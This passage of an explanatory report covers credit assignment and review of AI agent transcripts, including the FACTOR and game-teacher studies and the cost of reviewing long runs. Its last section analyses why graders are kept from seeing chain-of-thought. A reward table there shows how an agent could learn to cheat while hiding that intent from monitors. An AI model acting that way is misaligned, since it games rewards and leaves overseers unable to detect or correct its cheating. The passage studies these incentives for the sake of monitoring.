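The program sets V to b at the start and 0 at the end. The intermediate values cancel, so the credits always add up to G − b, however poor the estimates are. In the backup example, the expected outcome stays at 0.6 after the agent lists the files and drops to 0 after the deletion:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome before the step | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | |
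| Credit | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

The program estimates these expectations by returning to two saved points in a run and letting the agent continue four times from each. Every continuation from the point after the deletion would fail, revealing damage that the transcript doesn't show.

This works in the example if Tuesday's file is always damaged. If the file is usually sound, the model that estimates V will be trained on many identical transcripts that end well, and might put the expected outcome after the deletion at 0.9. Step 2 would then get a credit of +0.3, and the last step, when the bad score arrives, would get −0.9. The partial view therefore affects automatic credit assignment too.

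### Dividing an action's credit among tokens

A language model produces an action one token at a time, so FACTOR also divides the credit within each action. The teacher here is again a model, a frozen copy of the agent. This copy reads the output that followed the action and calculates how likely each token of the action now seems:

Δ_j = log P(token j | transcript and later output) − log P(token j | transcript).

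If the action's credit is negative, tokens that seem less likely in hindsight receive more of the blame. If it is positive, tokens that seem more likely receive more of the praise. For an action with L tokens, the weight of token j is

w_j = (1 − η) + η · L · softmax(s_j),

where s_j is Δ_j for a praised action and −Δ_j for a blamed one, within fixed limits. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, and η controls how much influence the copy has.

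Suppose an agent in a text-based household game issues the command "open fridge 2", which counts as three tokens, and the game replies that nothing happens. The action has a credit of −0.3. Given the reply, the copy assigns "2" a third of its previous probability and leaves the probabilities of the other two tokens unchanged. The shares are then 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With η = 0.5, the weights are 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4, so the tokens receive −0.24, −0.24 and −0.42, which still average −0.3. The copy can change how credit is divided among the tokens, but not the action's average credit or whether the credit is positive or negative.

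In the backup example, the only output after the deletion is "no error", so the copy has little basis for assigning more blame to one token than another. FACTOR also averages over the tokens in each action before it averages over actions. Otherwise, a 50-token action would count ten times as much as a 5-token action with the same credit.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments, all in simulated text environments:

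| Method | Household | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4% | 64.3% | 35.5% |
| SERL, an earlier method with hindsight weights for tokens | 89.8% | 80.0% | 44.7% |
| FACTOR | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |
| FACTOR without separate credit for actions | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| FACTOR without separate credit for tokens | 92.2% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

Each figure is an average of three training runs. Giving each action its own credit helped in all three environments, but dividing that credit among tokens made almost no difference on the household tasks. Randomly reassigning the credits among actions did not hurt performance on the shopping tasks, but it lowered the science score by 4 points, so accurate credit seems to matter more in longer tasks. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as SERL and 25% more time, but it still did better than a version of SERL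 trained longer to match its computing time.

### Trying other actions from a saved state

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) taught agents to play six games, including Snake and Tetris, that keep running while the agent decides what to do. During training, they used saved states to test alternative actions.

A recording of a language-model agent needs exact times. In one Snake game, turning left was safe when the agent observed the board. The agent took 824 milliseconds to respond, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The snake had therefore moved down before the turn took effect, and it ran into a deadly object. A transcript without times would not show why the snake died after a safe choice.

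Slow responses can make a better player lose. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, beat a fast model called Jev in five of six games when the games paused for each decision. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

Pan and colleagues therefore made GPT-6.1-sol the teacher and Jev the student. No person judged the recordings. In each round, the system went through five steps:

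1. Jev played ten tasks per game while the system recorded its observations, responses, delays and results.
2. GPT-6.1-sol studied the failures and tried other actions from saved states, with the game paused or slowed down.
3. It drafted written instructions, and Jev tested them at normal speed.
4. GPT-6.1-sol revised the instructions using both sets of results.
5. The system kept the new instructions only if they raised Jev's average score on ten separate tasks.

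Jev's own parameters never changed. After two rounds, its average on a further set of test tasks had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with improvements in all six games. The researchers also ran the first round without some of the practice:

| Source of the instructions | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 13.5 |
| Recordings only | 13.1 |
| Recordings and the teacher's practice | 14.1 |
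| Recordings and the student's practice | 13.1 |
| Recordings and both kinds of practice | 19.4 |

Studying the recordings alone did not help. Trying alternatives helped only slightly unless Jev also tested the resulting advice, presumably because an action that works in a paused game may come too late in a running one. The comparison is inexact because the versions had different amounts of practice and there were only ten test tasks per game.

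A human teacher could use saved states in the same way. In the backup example, they could restore a copy of the server from before step 2 and try to open Tuesday's file. But some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, affect things outside any saved state.

### The cost of reviewing long runs

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, which measures AI capabilities, put the 50% time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. This means the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

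The figure is the time a person would need to do the work, not to review it. If review took a tenth as long, reviewing 1,000 such runs would still take 1,600 hours, close to a year of full-time work. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators worked on much shorter tasks and still needed 30 to 40 minutes per transcript, at a cost of $12.66 each.

Even 40 minutes is too short to read a typical research transcript in *TRAIL* in full. These transcripts averaged about 287,000 tokens, or very roughly 215,000 words, which would take about 14 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Much of this text is probably repetition and formatting, but the annotators must have skipped a lot of it.

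A model can summarise the transcript first. *TraceSIR* (2026) uses one language-model agent to shorten transcripts, another to look for problems and their causes, and a third to write a report covering several runs. According to the paper, the quality of the analysis depends on the underlying models, particularly for complex coding tasks.

The web-agent results give some reason for caution about relying on summaries. A judge using Llama 3.3 had a precision of 67.7% when it read the actions, reasoning and final page, while another judge using the same model had a precision of 52.5% when it read summaries of how the pages changed. The two judges also differed in other ways, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. In another pair of judges, replacing the final screenshot with a written description made almost no difference.

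Summaries are especially likely to leave out what an agent failed to do. "Deleted the old backup and freed 40 GB" is a fair summary of the server transcript but omits that the agent never tested the remaining file. A teacher could use the summary to find steps that delete files, spend money or contact people, then read those steps in full. The teacher could also read a random sample of complete transcripts to see how often the summaries miss something important.

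Long runs can also fail in ways that short tests do not reveal. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of a long-horizon model, OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests and added monitoring of whole trajectories.

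### Reasoning withheld from graders

Laboratories sometimes deliberately leave an agent's reasoning out of the recording. During training, language models called graders score transcripts, and these scores affect the agent's reward. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a rule of withholding the chain of thought from these graders.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model that intends to cheat is easier to monitor if it writes down that intention in its reasoning. If a grader penalises what the model writes there, training may teach it to leave such intentions out, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

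Suppose cheating earns 1 point if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it, while honest work earns 0.4 on average. From the actions alone, the grader catches half of all cheating. If it also reads the reasoning, it catches 90% of the cheating that the agent writes about:

| Agent's behaviour | Average reward if the grader sees only actions | Average reward if the grader also sees reasoning |
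|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the grader reads the agent's reasoning, cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention earns the highest reward. When the grader sees only the actions, cheating earns the same reward whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so training does not directly favour hiding it. A separate monitor may then still find the plan to cheat in the reasoning.

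When the reasoning is hidden, the grader rewards cheating it could otherwise have caught. In this example, both kinds of cheating receive a higher reward than honest work. If the laboratory used the monitor's findings to lower the reward, it would bring back the agent's incentive to stay silent. It has to respond differently, for instance by changing the task so that the cheat no longer works. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for the grader to tell a lucky guess from a sound decision, though it prevents the grader from being misled by a false claim of success in the reasoning.

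Keeping graders from seeing a model's reasoning is difficult in practice. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses training runs in which OpenAI accidentally showed its graders the chain of thought. It adds that Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. The review mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that the exposure did not make its models harder to monitor.

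Human critiques can create the same incentive. If teachers mark down transcripts because the reasoning looks suspicious, an agent trained on those marks may learn to write more innocent-sounding reasoning while acting as before. A review tool could hide the reasoning from teachers who label actions for training, and show it only to investigators whose findings don't affect the agent's reward.
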